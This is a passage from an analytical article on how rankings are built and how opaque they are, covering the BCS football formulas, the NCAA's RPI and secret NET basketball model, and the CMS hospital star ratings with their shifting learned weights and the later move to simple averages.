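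Under the normal two-year rule, points from LIV's only ranked season will count until 2028. About two dozen of LIV's 2026 players, including Charles Howell III, were left out of the European offer and have few places to earn new points.

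## College football and basketball: secret formulas and trained models

Most American college teams never play each other. In the top division, 136 football teams play 12 or 13 games each and 365 men's basketball teams play 31 or 32, according to *The Science and Mythology of Sports Rankings* (Feldman, 2026). Someone therefore has to compare records against different opponents and decide who plays for the national title. From 1998 to 2013, college football used a formula with secret parts to decide. In college basketball, a committee of 12 people decides. It sorts the teams with a secret model that the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs the tournament, trained on past games.

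### How football picked its finalists

The Bowl Championship Series (BCS) existed to match the two best college football teams in a final. At first, a team's score was the sum of its average rank in a sportswriters' poll and a coaches' poll, its average rank in several computer ratings, a figure for schedule difficulty, and one point for each loss. The two teams with the lowest scores played for the title.

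Three of the first six seasons ended in a dispute over who had reached the final, and the BCS changed the formula each time.

| Season | Disputed result | Change to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Florida State reached the final ahead of Miami, which had beaten it | A bonus for beating highly ranked teams |
| 2001 | Nebraska reached the final after losing its last regular game 62–36 | Computer ratings could no longer use winning margins |
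| 2003 | Southern California came first in both polls but missed the final | Each poll and the computer average got a third of the weight, and the other components disappeared |

The BCS included computer ratings to counterbalance the voters' biases. When these ratings kept the voters' favourite out of the final in 2003, the BCS responded by giving the polls two-thirds of the weight. In effect, it adjusted the weights to reproduce the polls, based on a single season. Feldman, who rated lacrosse teams for two decades and has advised an NCAA committee, recommends revising a ranking based on evidence, not in reaction to one controversial result.

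The Associated Press withdrew the sportswriters' poll after the 2004 season, and a poll by the research firm Harris Interactive took its place. A team's score was then

$$S_i = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{H_i}{H_{\max}} + \frac{C_i}{C_{\max}} + \frac{K_i}{100}\right)$$

where $H_i$ and $C_i$ are its points in the Harris and coaches' polls, each divided by the most points a team could get. $K_i$ comes from six computer ratings, each of which gave 25 points to its first team, 24 to its second and so on. The BCS dropped each team's best and worst results and added up the other four. A team that the computers ranked 1st, 2nd, 2nd, 3rd, 5th and 9th would get 24 + 24 + 23 + 21, or 92 points.

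Individuals designed all six ratings. For example, Richard Billingsley, a former minister in Oklahoma, started rating teams as a hobby. Five of the six formulas were secret because their designers chose to withhold them, not as a side effect of machine learning.

Wesley Colley was the exception. His published method uses only wins and losses. If team $i$ has $w_i$ wins and $l_i$ losses in $n_i$ games, its rating is

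$$r_i = \frac{1 + (w_i - l_i)/2 + \sum_j r_j}{2 + n_i}$$

where the sum adds up its opponents' ratings, one for each game. A team with 10 wins and 2 losses against opponents with an average rating of 0.5 gets (1 + 4 + 6)/14, or 0.786. Since each rating depends on the opponents' ratings, a computer solves all the equations together, and one missing result can shift the ratings of teams that had nothing to do with that game.

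### The missing game of 2010

In December 2010, Colley's data for the final standings were missing a playoff game between Western Illinois and Appalachian State, two colleges from the division below. Jerry Palm, who ran a website about the BCS, found the error, according to Sports Illustrated's *BCS math error proved minute; the larger problem more troubling* (2010).

With the game restored, Louisiana State (LSU) and Boise State swapped 9th and 10th place in Colley's ratings. Each place in one computer rating was worth 1/300, or 0.0033, in the overall score, so the swap moved Boise State up by 0.0067 relative to LSU, which had led by only 0.0063. Boise State rose to 10th in the BCS standings and LSU fell to 11th. Alabama and Nebraska also swapped places, at 17th and 18th.

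The correction didn't affect any of the season's final games, but a similar error elsewhere could have. Stanford had a guaranteed place in one of the most lucrative games because it finished fourth, and might have lost that place if it had finished fifth.

Bill Hancock, who ran the BCS, had said that October that the designers checked one another's work "with a fine-tooth comb". After the correction, Hancock called the error unacceptable. The BCS credited Colley with discovering it and didn't mention Palm, although Associated Press (2010) reports that Colley gave Palm the credit. NBC Sports' *How many BCS computers have data entry errors* (2008) describes two earlier games that Colley had left out, omissions that Palm had also noticed.

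The other five designers refused to show their formulas even to the BCS, so nobody could have caught their mistakes in this way, and it would be unfair to conclude that only Colley was careless. Boise State's president complained in an email quoted by Arab News that colleges had "no idea of how accurate its rankings are" from week to week. In 2014 a playoff replaced the BCS, and a committee took over from the formula.

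### Basketball's public formula

From 1981 to 2018, the men's basketball committee sorted teams by the Rating Percentage Index (RPI). The NCAA gives the formula as

$$\text{RPI} = 0.25\,W + 0.50\,O + 0.25\,OO$$

where $W$ is the team's winning percentage, $O$ is its opponents' and $OO$ is its opponents' opponents'. Anyone with the season's results could calculate it.

The formula's best-known fault is that a win can lower a team's rating. Suppose a team has won 20 of 25 games and then either beats a team that wins 20 percent of its games or loses to one that wins 90 percent. The weaker team's opponents win 45 percent of their games, and the stronger team's opponents win 60 percent.

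| | Before | After beating the weak team | After losing to the strong team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own winning percentage | .800 | .808 | .769 |
| Opponents' | .600 | .585 | .612 |
| Opponents' opponents' | .550 | .546 | .552 |
| RPI | .6375 | .6308 | .6361 |

The win lowers the team's RPI nearly five times as much as the loss. A coach who understood this could improve the team's RPI by choosing opponents carefully. *Introducing Powerwise (PWR)* (2025), which proposes another method for college lacrosse, also criticises the RPI for ignoring winning margins and reacting too strongly to irrelevant games.

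Critics can easily overstate the schedule's influence. It has 75 percent of the stated weight, but a team's own winning percentage varies much more than an average over some 30 opponents. If the three components had standard deviations of 0.16, 0.06 and 0.03 and were uncorrelated, their effective weights would be about 63, 35 and 2 percent. The schedule would then account for little more than a third of the differences between teams' ratings, but one badly chosen opponent could still hurt a team's rating.

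In 2013 the committee's chair, Mike Bobinski, said that an NCAA statistician had compared the major rankings with tournament results and found that the RPI predicted best. The Harvard Sports Analysis Collective (2013) was sceptical because rival ratings used winning margins and the RPI didn't. The comparison may also have been partly circular, because the committee used the RPI to seed teams and a better seed means weaker opponents in the early rounds. Teams with a high RPI would therefore have won more games even if the RPI had overrated them a little.

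### From five components to two

On August 22, 2018, the NCAA announced that the NCAA Evaluation Tool (NET) would replace the RPI, according to Sports Illustrated's *NCAA Introduces NET Ranking System to Replace RPI* (2018). The Spokesman-Review reported that Mark Few, Gonzaga's coach, had suggested combining the prominent existing ratings. The NCAA consulted the designers of several of those ratings, then built its own with Google Cloud, where it was moving more than 80 years of sports data.

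The first version had five components, which Sports Illustrated's *The Five Factors Behind the NCAA's NET Ranking System* sets out:

| Component | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Team Value Index | An unpublished algorithm that rewards beating good teams |
| Net efficiency | Points scored per possession minus points allowed per possession |
| Winning percentage | Wins divided by games |
| Adjusted winning percentage | A win counts 1.4 on the road, 1.0 at a neutral site and 0.6 at home; a loss counts −0.6, −1.0 and −1.4 |
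| Scoring margin | At most 10 points per game, and 1 point for any overtime game |

The ranking mixed learned and assigned weights. An algorithm fitted parts of the model to past games, but the values for road and home results look like round numbers that people chose. Those values made one road win worth two and a third home wins. People also decided that a game in November should count as much as one in March.

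The cap on winning margins was meant to discourage teams from running up the score, but it left a large loophole because net efficiency had no cap. In a game with 70 possessions each, a 30-point win counted as 10 points of scoring margin, the same as a 10-point win. But the 30-point win added 0.43 points per possession to net efficiency, compared with 0.14 for the 10-point win.

The NCAA announced that its developers used late-season and tournament games as "test sets" and that the model was "optimized until it was as accurate as possible", as quoted in CBS Sports' *The NCAA Tournament committee will select and seed teams using a new ranking system*. If the developers kept adjusting the model to do well on those games, its accuracy on them would overstate how well it predicts new ones.

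The first rankings came out that November, with Ohio State first and Loyola Marymount tenth, just ahead of Kansas. *College Basketball Rating (CBR)*, which proposes a rival metric, describes heavy criticism of the margin cap and of efficiency figures that ignored opponents' strength. The NCAA says it designed NET to work best in March and publishes early rankings only because people ask for them. That is a fair defence of some strange results after six games, but more games would not have fixed an efficiency figure that ignored opponents' strength.

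In May 2020 the NCAA cut the NET's five components to two, according to Rivals' *NCAA alters NET formula for 2020-21 season*. It kept the Team Value Index and a version of net efficiency adjusted for opponent and location. Values learned from the data replaced the hand-set location adjustments of 1.4 and 0.6. The men's and women's models have separate weights, each set trained only on its own sport's games.

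An NCAA official told Palm, by then writing for CBS Sports, that efficiency now counted "considerably" more than the Team Value Index, according to CBS Sports' *The NCAA overhauls the NET ratings*. In the first two years, the Team Value Index had counted more because the committee wanted results to matter more than margins. Two more seasons of games could hardly have reversed the order without a redesign. Outsiders don't know the weights and can't tell whether someone chose the new balance or the training produced it.

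The NCAA also says that scoring margin is no longer a factor. That is true only of the separate component. If both teams have $N$ possessions, net efficiency before any adjustment is

$$\frac{\text{points for} - \text{points against}}{N}$$

which is the scoring margin divided by the number of possessions, now without a cap.

### "No static 'formula'"

The NCAA says it will not release the algorithm because NET uses machine learning models, which take many lines of code, and because the calculations adjust to new results every day, so there is "no static 'formula'".

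The explanation confuses the program with its output. Let $H$ be the games of past seasons, $D_t$ the current season's results up to day $t$, and $\theta_t$ the model's weights and other parameters that day. A model that retrains itself daily works like this:

$$\theta_t = A(H, D_t), \qquad r_t = f(D_t, \theta_t)$$

The training procedure $A$ produces the parameters, and the scoring procedure $f$ uses them and the game results to compute ratings $r_t$. The ratings change every day, and the parameters may too, but the code for $A$ and $f$ stays the same until someone rewrites it. The NCAA could publish the code and training data once, then add a dated file of parameters with each new ranking. If training uses random numbers, the NCAA would also have to publish the random seed.

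The NCAA published the RPI formula even though the ratings changed daily. Colley's ratings also changed with each week's games. Feldman says that to reproduce ratings a computer calculates in repeated rounds, outsiders need either the original code or the starting values, formulas, stopping rule and treatment of exceptional cases. All of these can be put in a file, even if it is a long one.

A model that learns its weights can still have a formula short enough to print. *College Basketball Rating (CBR)* fits a logistic regression to 5,909 games from the 2018–19 season and lists the coefficients. A rebound of the opponent's missed shot counts 0.379 in a team's favour, and a turnover counts 0.345 against it. The regression subtracts 0.075 for a rebound of the team's own missed shot, because teams that miss more shots get more of these rebounds. A coach who finds that weight absurd can object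 to it because it is published, whereas NET may contain equally odd weights that coaches can't see.

The logistic regression did slightly better than both a support vector machine and a more complex method on games from the following season. Its task was to tell winners from losers using statistics from the same game, which is much easier than NET's task, so the result doesn't prove that a simple model could replace NET.

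Dan Gavitt, the NCAA's head of basketball, had given a different reason in 2018, calling formulas "archaic" and suggesting that people might not easily understand the new algorithms. Palm replied in CBS Sports' *The NCAA Tournament committee should come clean* that an algorithm is too complex to use if people, including the committee, can't understand it. That goes too far, since people sensibly rely on many calculations they couldn't do themselves. Palm's other argument is much stronger. Colleges report their own data, and every year after the RPI formula became public, Palm redid the calculation and found mistakes in the NCAA's figures. Everyone can benefit from such checks even if only one person is able to run the code.

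The NCAA's explanation leaves out two better arguments for secrecy. A coach who knew every parameter could look for ways to exploit them, and outside contractors might own some of the code.

### How well NET predicts

Wu, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *NCAA Bracket Prediction Using Machine Learning and Combinatorial Fusion Analysis*, compared ten public rankings on the 2024 men's tournament by checking how often the higher-ranked team won. NET tied for first with 73.02 percent, and the worst ranking got 66.67 percent. Their own combination of three models got 74.60 percent.

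These percentages correspond to 46, 42 and 47 correct results out of 63 games. With so few games, each count has a standard error of about three and a half, so one tournament can't establish that NET is better than its rivals. The RPI wasn't among the ten, so the comparison doesn't show whether the NCAA gained anything by replacing it. The NCAA probably did, because earlier research that Feldman cites found that methods using winning margins are among the best predictors.

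Prediction may be the wrong goal for a ranking. Feldman distinguishes the best team from the most deserving one, much as the golf ranking's officials distinguish predicted results from achievement. A team that loses five close games to excellent opponents may be better than its record suggests, but the losses still count against what it has achieved. Feldman notes that the basketball committee leans towards results when it selects teams and towards predictions when it seeds them. NET combines results and predictions in one number, in proportions that only the NCAA knows.

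### Quadrants and smaller conferences

The committee mainly uses NET to sort each team's games into four quadrants by difficulty. For men, a Quadrant 1 game is a home game against a top-30 team, a neutral-site game against a top-50 team, or an away game against a top-75 team. For women, the limits are top 25, top 35 and top 45. Quadrant 1 wins are among the strongest arguments for selecting a team, according to *What is the NET* (McGuire, 2025).

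The NCAA (2025) has said that the limits reflect a regression that predicts a top team's chance of winning from both teams' NET ranks and the game's location. The men's limits of 30, 50 and 75 can't have started that way. CBS Sports' 2018 report shows that the committee had used them with the RPI the season before and carried them over to the NET. A regression may have supported them later.

The quadrant system puts good teams in weak conferences at a disadvantage. Colleges play most of their games within their conference, and such a team may have no conference opponent in the top 75. It then has to find Quadrant 1 games elsewhere, but major teams have little reason to visit a dangerous opponent. In 2020 Palm predicted that the new NET would favor the big conferences even more, because their teams could schedule weak opponents and make up for it by beating them by large margins.

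The prediction doesn't necessarily follow, because NET now adjusts efficiency for the opponent. A 40-point win need not help a team that the model predicted would win by 45. Outsiders don't need the formula to test whether the adjustment is large enough, because the rankings and results are public. They could check whether small-conference teams beat large-conference teams more often than their NET ranks imply. A similar test exposed the bias in the golf ranking.

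*College Basketball Rating (CBR)* would have replaced six of the 36 teams the committee selected in 2019. Lipscomb, a small-conference team among the replacements, reached the final of the National Invitation Tournament (NIT), the NCAA's second men's tournament. The six replacements won 16 of 21 games there, while the six teams the committee chose instead won two of eight in the main tournament. But the NIT is for teams that missed the main tournament, so its opponents are weaker and the records are hard to compare.

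### Wins Above Bubble

A newer measure deals with weak schedules more directly. Wins Above Bubble (WAB) compares a team's wins with the number that an average team on the border of selection, a "bubble team", would expect from the same schedule:

$$\text{WAB} = W - \sum_g p_g$$

Here $W$ is the number of wins and $p_g$ is the bubble team's chance of winning game $g$. If that chance is 98 percent, a win adds 0.02 and a loss subtracts 0.98. If it is 25 percent, a win adds 0.75 and a loss subtracts 0.25. Unlike the RPI, WAB never falls after a win, and it has no jump between an opponent ranked 30th and one ranked 31st.

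The men's committee first used WAB in 2024–25, and the women's committee added it in July 2025. Nixon (2025) explains in *DI Women's Basketball Committee announces selection enhancements* that WAB takes opponents' strength from NET, and that the women's version defines the bubble team as the one ranked 45th in NET. A mistake in NET can therefore carry over into WAB, and an outsider who knows WAB's simple formula still can't reproduce the probabilities it uses.

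McGuire's *Explaining NCAA Tournament Selection Criteria* (2025) describes the five rankings from outside the NCAA that the men's committee also sees. Two, KPI and Strength of Record, measure results. The other three, KenPom, Torvik and ESPN's Basketball Power Index (BPI), predict future performance. Their designers made different choices from the NCAA's. For example, Torvik gives full weight to games from the last 40 days and reduces it to 60 percent for games more than 80 days old, whereas NET does not weight games by date.

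The NIT's rules for its old 32-team field reserved some places for teams with the best average across all seven measures. This was close to Few's original idea, but an equal average still gives NET and BPI extra influence. Each affects two of the seven measures, because WAB depends on NET and Strength of Record depends on BPI.

### Twelve secret ballots

Conference champions qualify for the tournament automatically, and the committee chooses the remaining teams, however the measures rank them. Its members are college athletics directors and conference commissioners who serve for five years. As the NCAA describes the men's process, members repeatedly choose eight teams from those under consideration and rank them from 1 to 8. The four teams with the lowest total ranks go into the tournament, and the other four stay for the next ballot.

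The committee also produces a composite ranking, with equal weights on its members' opinions. Each member privately decides how much to value NET, WAB or having watched a team play. In NET's first season, the rankings seemed to matter little for teams on the bubble, according to The Comeback's *It turns out the NET rankings meant very little*.

Committee members can't vote for their own college and have to leave the room when the others discuss it, but they can vote on its rivals. The four most powerful conferences have one seat each, the next seven share four, and those ranked 12th to 31st share another four. Feldman cites two studies, both older than NET, that found conference bias in selection and seeding.

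For 2026–27, the NCAA has expanded the men's and women's tournaments from 68 teams to 76. Michigan Public (2026) reports that new advertising for alcoholic drinks will help pay for this and more than $131 million of the new revenue will go to colleges that get in. The men's committee now selects 44 teams, up from 37 a year earlier. The NIT is shrinking from 32 teams to 24 (Straziscar, 2026, *NIT and WBIT Announce New Tournament Structures and NIT Championship Site*), so the two men's tournaments still have 100 places between them. Expansion helps the teams that would have just missed the old field, but the first team left out, now the 45th candidate instead of the 38th, still has the same complaint.

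That team would know whom to ask, because the committee approved NET, uses it and chooses the field, and its chair answers questions in public. But the team can't get a full answer, because the members vote by secret ballot and even the chair may be unable to explain the team's NET rank. The published procedure has rules for breaking ties and for conflicts of interest, but none for an appeal. The committee has good reason to keep its ballots secret, since members might otherwise face pressure from their own conferences, but it has no comparable reason to keep the model secret.

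## U.S. hospital star ratings: from learned weights back to equal ones

The NCAA keeps the code of its basketball model secret. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main U.S. public health insurance programmes, also used learned weights in its hospital ratings. It published the code, but hospitals still couldn't predict their ratings.

CMS began giving hospitals an overall rating of one to five stars in July 2016. The stars are meant for patients, but hospitals also use them when negotiating payments with insurers, according to Chicago Booth's *A Problem with Hospital Ratings*. A latent variable model set many of the weights until 2021, when CMS replaced it with simple averages.

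### How the rating worked in 2018

YNHHSC/CORE's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Request* (2019), a consultation paper from the Yale centre that developed the rating for CMS, describes how the rating combined 57 indicators in seven groups. Mortality, readmission, safety of care and patient experience each counted for 22 percent of the total. Effectiveness, timeliness and efficient use of medical imaging each counted for 4 percent. CMS set these group weights after consulting experts, patient advocates and the public.

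The model learned each indicator's weight within its group. Adelman (2020) explains in *An Efficient Frontier Approach to Scoring and Ranking Hospital Performance* that hospitals and others could accept the group weights, but nobody knew how to weight the individual indicators rationally. CMS also wanted to add and drop indicators without assigning new weights each time.

In the last step, a clustering algorithm turned total scores into stars by dividing the hospitals into five categories, so that each hospital's score was closer to the average of its own category than to that of any other. The cut-offs therefore moved whenever the scores of other hospitals did.

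The model for each group was

$$Y_{jh} = \mu_j + \gamma_j \alpha_h + e_{jh}$$

where $Y_{jh}$ is hospital $h$'s standardised result on indicator $j$, $\mu_j$ is the indicator's average and $e_{jh}$ is random error with variance $\sigma_j^2$. The hospital's hidden quality, $\alpha_h$, is the same for every indicator in the group. The loading, $\gamma_j$, is the indicator's correlation with that quality.

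In the model, the correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings. If three indicators all have correlations of 0.5 with one another, each gets a loading of about 0.71, because 0.71 times 0.71 is about 0.5. An indicator uncorrelated with the others should get a loading near zero.

A hospital's score for the group is then

$$\hat{\alpha}_h = \frac{\sum_j w_{jh}\,(\gamma_j/\sigma_j^2)\,(Y_{jh}-\mu_j)}{1+\sum_j w_{jh}\,\gamma_j^2/\sigma_j^2}$$

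where $w_{jh}$ depends on volume, usually the number of patients behind the result. An indicator counts in proportion to $\gamma_j/\sigma_j^2$, and one with a high loading also has a small error variance. At equal volume, an indicator with a loading of 0.9 therefore counts about 23 times as much as one with a loading of 0.2.

Volume also affected the loadings. The fitting procedure treated a hospital with three times the average volume much as if it had reported the same result three times. It could then wrongly count the perfect agreement among those repeated results as evidence of a hidden quality. An indicator with most of its volume in a few large hospitals could therefore get a high loading without agreeing with any other indicator. YNHHSC/CORE did not know exactly why some loadings were lopsided, but it also suspected the uneven volumes.

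### One indicator in charge of safety

The model worked well for mortality, where the indicators are similar. Their loadings ranged from 0.3 to 0.75, and none changed by more than 0.05 from one period to the next.

The eight safety indicators had less in common. Six measured infections, one measured complications after hip and knee replacements, and one, PSI-90, was a composite of ten complications such as pressure ulcers and falls. PSI-90 usually had a loading above 0.90, while no other safety indicator had a loading above 0.20.

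YNHHSC/CORE tried other ways of allowing for volume. The table shows the loadings that each produced from the same data, those for February 2019.

| Safety indicator | Volume (the method in use) | Logarithm of volume | Width of confidence interval | No adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-90 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Hip and knee complications | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Bloodstream infections from central lines | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
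| Urinary infections from catheters | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Infections after colon surgery | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Infections after hysterectomy | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| MRSA infections | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| *C. difficile* infections | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

By the formula above, PSI-90 had about 92 percent of the weight in the safety score of a hospital with average volumes. Without the adjustment for volume, it would have had about 4 percent. An algorithm learned the weights, but they depended largely on the technical decision to adjust for volume, and nobody had decided that PSI-90 should make up nearly all of the safety score.

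The lopsided loadings also benefited some hospitals with high infection rates. Adelman found that none of the 651 critical access hospitals, which are small and rural, reported PSI-90 in December 2017. Some reported only *C. difficile* infections, which then had a loading of 0.01, so their safety scores were close to average whether their infection rates were very high or very low.

### The ratings CMS withheld

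In May 2018 CMS showed hospitals the ratings it planned to publish in July. The method was the same as in December 2017, but much of the data was new. PSI-90, for example, had an entirely new data period, a new system of diagnosis codes and new weights for its ten components. According to Adelman, the weight in the safety group shifted from PSI-90 to hip and knee complications, which affect far fewer patients.

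Rush University Medical Center in Chicago learned that it would fall from five stars to three, although it had improved on many indicators. Journal of AHIMA reports that Rush's staff recreated the CMS model and traced the drop to the safety group. *Hospital says CMS star rating system has been wrong for two years*, in Healthcare Facilities Today, reports Rush's estimate that a single indicator made up about 98 percent of the safety score. Rush complained only after it had lost stars, but it also criticized the earlier editions, from which it had benefited.

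A CMS spokesperson told Hospital Peer Review that Rush's analysis was "inaccurate" and that nobody had demonstrated a miscalculation. But a program can run as designed and still give nearly all the weight to an indicator no panel would have chosen. In June 2018 CMS postponed the new ratings, which it never published.

YNHHSC/CORE later counted how many hospitals moved by at least two stars:

| Period | Hospitals | Fell two stars or more | Rose two stars or more | Total share |
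|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 to July 2017 | 3,556 | 20 | 10 | 0.8% |
| July to December 2017 | 3,600 | 17 | 52 | 1.9% |
| December 2017 to July 2018 | 3,630 | 73 | 79 | 4.2% |

The paper calls the July 2018 changes modest, and they were overall, but not for the 152 hospitals that moved that far. The counts may differ from what hospitals saw in their previews, because YNHHSC/CORE seems to have recalculated every period with a single method. A revised method can move far more hospitals than new data can. When CMS changed several steps of the calculation in December 2017, the share of hospitals with five stars rose from about 2 to about 10 percent, according to Open Minds' *Under New CMS Hospital Care Rating Methodology, More Hospitals Earn Highest*.

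The July 2018 data also produced a significantly negative loading for infections after hysterectomy, which implied that a hospital would lower its safety score by preventing them. The loading was tiny (YNHHSC/CORE gives it as −0.01 in one place and −0.04 in another) and made little difference to any rating. CMS still changed the program to drop any indicator with a significantly negative loading, although infections after hysterectomy are a safety problem whether or not they correlate with other problems.

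### How a hospital can improve and score lower

Adelman uses a small example to show how weight can jump between indicators. The correlation between indicators A and B is just over 0.5, the correlation between C and D is just under 0.5, and the two pairs are unrelated. A model with one hidden quality can represent only one pair, so it puts all the weight on A and B. If the correlation between C and D becomes the larger one the next year, all the weight moves to C and D.

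Suppose a hospital is 1.0 standard deviation above average on indicators A and B, and 0.2 above on C and D. The next year it improves to 1.2 on A and B and 0.6 on C and D. If the weight shifts from A and B to C and D, its score falls from about 0.94 to 0.57, even though it improved on every indicator relative to the other hospitals. Adelman calls this "knife-edge" instability.

CMS's own tests suggest that the safety group was close to such an edge. For the February 2019 ratings, CMS began measuring the volume of the six infection indicators by figures such as patient days instead of predicted infections. YNHHSC/CORE apparently reran the July 2018 data this way, and the loadings were 0.88 for PSI-90 and 0.20 for hip and knee complications, much as before the upset. In another test, it replaced PSI-90 with its ten components and split the safety group in two. The loading of hip and knee complications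 then went from 0.42 to 0.98 and back to 0.43 over three successive periods.

Rush got four stars in February 2019. Its chief analytics officer, Bala Hota, says in Rush University's *Rush Hospitals Receive Four Stars* that such rating changes have more to do with measurement than with quality. Rush would have reason to say this whatever the cause, but the loadings support the claim.

Adelman proposed calculating separate weights for each hospital, chosen to favour that hospital within limits that make indicators affecting more patients count for more. Under certain conditions, a hospital that improved on every indicator could never get a lower score. That guarantee is valuable, but patients might find it odd that two neighbouring hospitals had different weights. The rankings also weren't visibly steadier in ordinary times. Between October 2016 and December 2017, about 61 percent of the hospitals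 in the top fifth stayed there under either method.

### What the published code could and could not do

CMS had made the code and data for its ratings freely available. Without them, Rush could hardly have found out why its rating fell, and CMS might have published the July ratings.

But hospitals could not use the code to predict what would count the next year, because the loadings depended on correlations across thousands of hospitals, which nobody could know until the new data came in. An administrator choosing in 2017 between preventing bloodstream infections and improving hip surgery could have learned from the code that neither had much weight at the time, but not that hip and knee complications were about to dominate the safety score. Adelman compares the system to a teacher who waits until the semester is over to announce how much quizzes, papers and tests count.

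Using the code also took money and skill. The University of Chicago Medicine, the Association of American Medical Colleges and Vizient, a hospital data company, worked with Rush on its analysis. A 25-bed rural hospital could download the same program but had much less chance of building a case from it.

### The consultation of 2019

CMS held nine listening sessions in the autumn of 2018 and opened a public consultation the following February. CMS (2019) reports that it received more than 800 comments, and the American Association for Physician Leadership reports that they came from 140 individuals and organisations. In a response posted by ASHE (2019), the American Hospital Association urged CMS to take the existing ratings off its website until it had improved the method.

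The main question was whether to replace the learned weights within groups with explicit ones. YNHHSC/CORE argued that the latent variable model could handle missing results, allow for differences in precision and adapt when CMS added or dropped an indicator. Letting data determine the weights "may reduce arbitrariness", the paper says, but also makes it harder to see how a hospital's results will translate into stars. Explicit weights would be easier to understand, but people would have to agree on them and might not.

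The paper illustrates the difficulty with two hospitals and three death rates, which it has standardised so that higher numbers are better.

| Deaths after | Hospital A | Hospital B | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1/3 | 0.45 |
| Heart failure | −0.7 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.35 |
| Pneumonia | 1.5 | −0.7 | 1/3 | 0.20 |

With equal weights, both hospitals score 0.333. With the unequal weights, A scores 0.145 and B scores 0.605. If heart attack and pneumonia exchanged their unequal weights, A would score 0.470 and B would score 0.055. Each hospital therefore has a reason to lobby for the weights that favor it, and it is easy to calculate which one gains.

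Some members of the expert panel wanted the best method, however complex, with clearer explanations for hospitals. Others thought a simpler method would be more transparent. The safety loadings didn't measure anything stable, which weakened the case for learned weights. Using the model moved the arbitrary decision from the choice of weights to the handling of volume, where few people would think to look for it. The fear of endless disagreement also seems exaggerated, since CMS had already settled the more important question of how much each group should count.

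CMS also considered averaging each hospital's new score with its previous one. Weighting the two equally would have cut the number of hospitals moving two or more stars in July 2018 from 152 to 15. The expert panel and the advisory groups of patients and hospital leaders all opposed this because they wanted the most current data. Averaging would also have let a hospital that had become worse keep its old stars longer.

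### Letting patients set the weights

Another proposal would have let visitors to the website choose the group weights by rating each of the seven groups as 1 (not very important), 2 (somewhat important) or 3 (very important). CMS would have calculated the hospital ratings in advance for all $3^7$, or 2,187, possible sets of answers.

| Group | Hospital's score | User A's answer | User B's answer |
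|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 1.4 | 3 | 1 |
| Readmission | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Safety of care | 0.7 | 3 | 2 |
| Patient experience | 1.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Effectiveness | −0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Timeliness | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Imaging | 0.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Weighted average | | 0.671 | 0.564 |

The paper prints User B's result as 0.465, but the sum is 0.564. The hospital would look better to User A than to User B, though it might get the same number of stars, since the stars would also depend on how other hospitals scored under A's weights.

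With the three-point scale, users could not have made one group count more than three times as much as another, while CMS's own weights of 22 and 4 percent have a ratio of 5.5. Users also could not have changed the weights within a group, so someone who rated safety as very important would mostly have been giving weight to PSI-90 without knowing it.

The expert panel liked the idea, but the patients' group was divided. Some of its members expected the tool to be confusing and preferred filters for location and type of hospital. Hospitals would also have had no single rating to work towards. The proposal would at least have made it clear that no one set of group weights suits every patient, since someone who needs a hip replacement has good reason to weight the groups differently from someone with heart failure.

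### Simple averages from 2021

In August 2019 CMS announced that it would keep the old method for the 2020 ratings and change it in 2021. The American Hospital Association said it was "disappointed" that CMS would keep using a flawed approach in the meantime (AHA 2019).

According to AAMC (2021), a presentation by the Association of American Medical Colleges, CMS dropped the latent variable model because it was hard to understand and hospitals couldn't predict its loadings. A group score is now the simple average of the hospital's standardised results in that group. CMS also merged the three small groups into one, called timely and effective care, with a weight of 12 percent. The four large groups each kept their weight of 22 percent.

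For a hospital that reports all eight safety indicators, PSI-90 now counts for an eighth of the safety score, or less than 3 percent of the total, down from about 20 percent. Hospitals know this weight before the year begins, and changes in national correlations can't alter it. They still can't predict their stars exactly, because standardisation and the cut-offs depend on how other hospitals perform.

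CMS has no independent measure of overall quality to test the new scores against, so Dawes's case for equal weights does not settle whether they are more accurate. Equal weights also make a death rate based on 50 heart failure patients count as much as one based on thousands of pneumonia patients, although chance affects the first far more. The old model was meant to avoid this problem.

CMS also began comparing hospitals only with others that report results in the same number of groups: three, four or five. An expert panel convened by the National Quality Forum (2020) had not generally agreed with this plan. The change addresses the complaint that small hospitals gain from reporting less, but it also means that two five-star hospitals may have been compared with different sets of hospitals.

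Fewer hospitals did well in the first edition under the new method, in April 2021. According to figures from Chicago Booth, the share of rated hospitals with one or two stars rose from about 26 percent in January 2020 to 35 percent, and the share with four stars fell from about 32 percent to 24 percent. The share with five stars stayed at about 11 percent. New data and the new comparison groups also contributed to these changes, so the switch to simple averages doesn't account for all of them.

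### Half the stars still depend on the method

Dropping the learned weights did not make the ratings robust. *Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings Using the Current Technical Specification* (Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos, 2022) recalculated the ratings of 3,339 hospitals with reasonable alternative methods. It tested the April 2021 edition, so its results concern the simple averages, not the latent variable model.

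They changed three parts of the method, first one at a time and then together in 10,000 simulations.

| Change to the 2021 method | Hospitals with a different rating |
|---|---|
| Score each indicator against fixed standards instead of the average | 55.4% |
| Group the indicators by their correlations | 31.9% |
| Give the five groups equal weights | 24.5% |
| All three varied together, on average | 51.8% |

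The choice of how to standardise the measures mattered most. It affects more hospitals than the choice of weights, but people who argue only about weights can overlook it. Emergency patients at the average hospital spend 151 minutes between arrival and departure. A hospital with that time gets a z-score of 0, in the middle of the scale. Under the fixed standard that Barclay and colleagues devised, it gets 99 out of 100, because they saw little harm in a wait of that length.

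Equal group weights moved the typical hospital by 2.6 percentile points, yet a quarter of hospitals got a different rating. About 800 went up and about 20 went down. If only the order of hospitals had changed, roughly as many would have gone down as up, so the cut-offs between the stars must have moved. A hospital can therefore gain or lose a star while its rank hardly changes.

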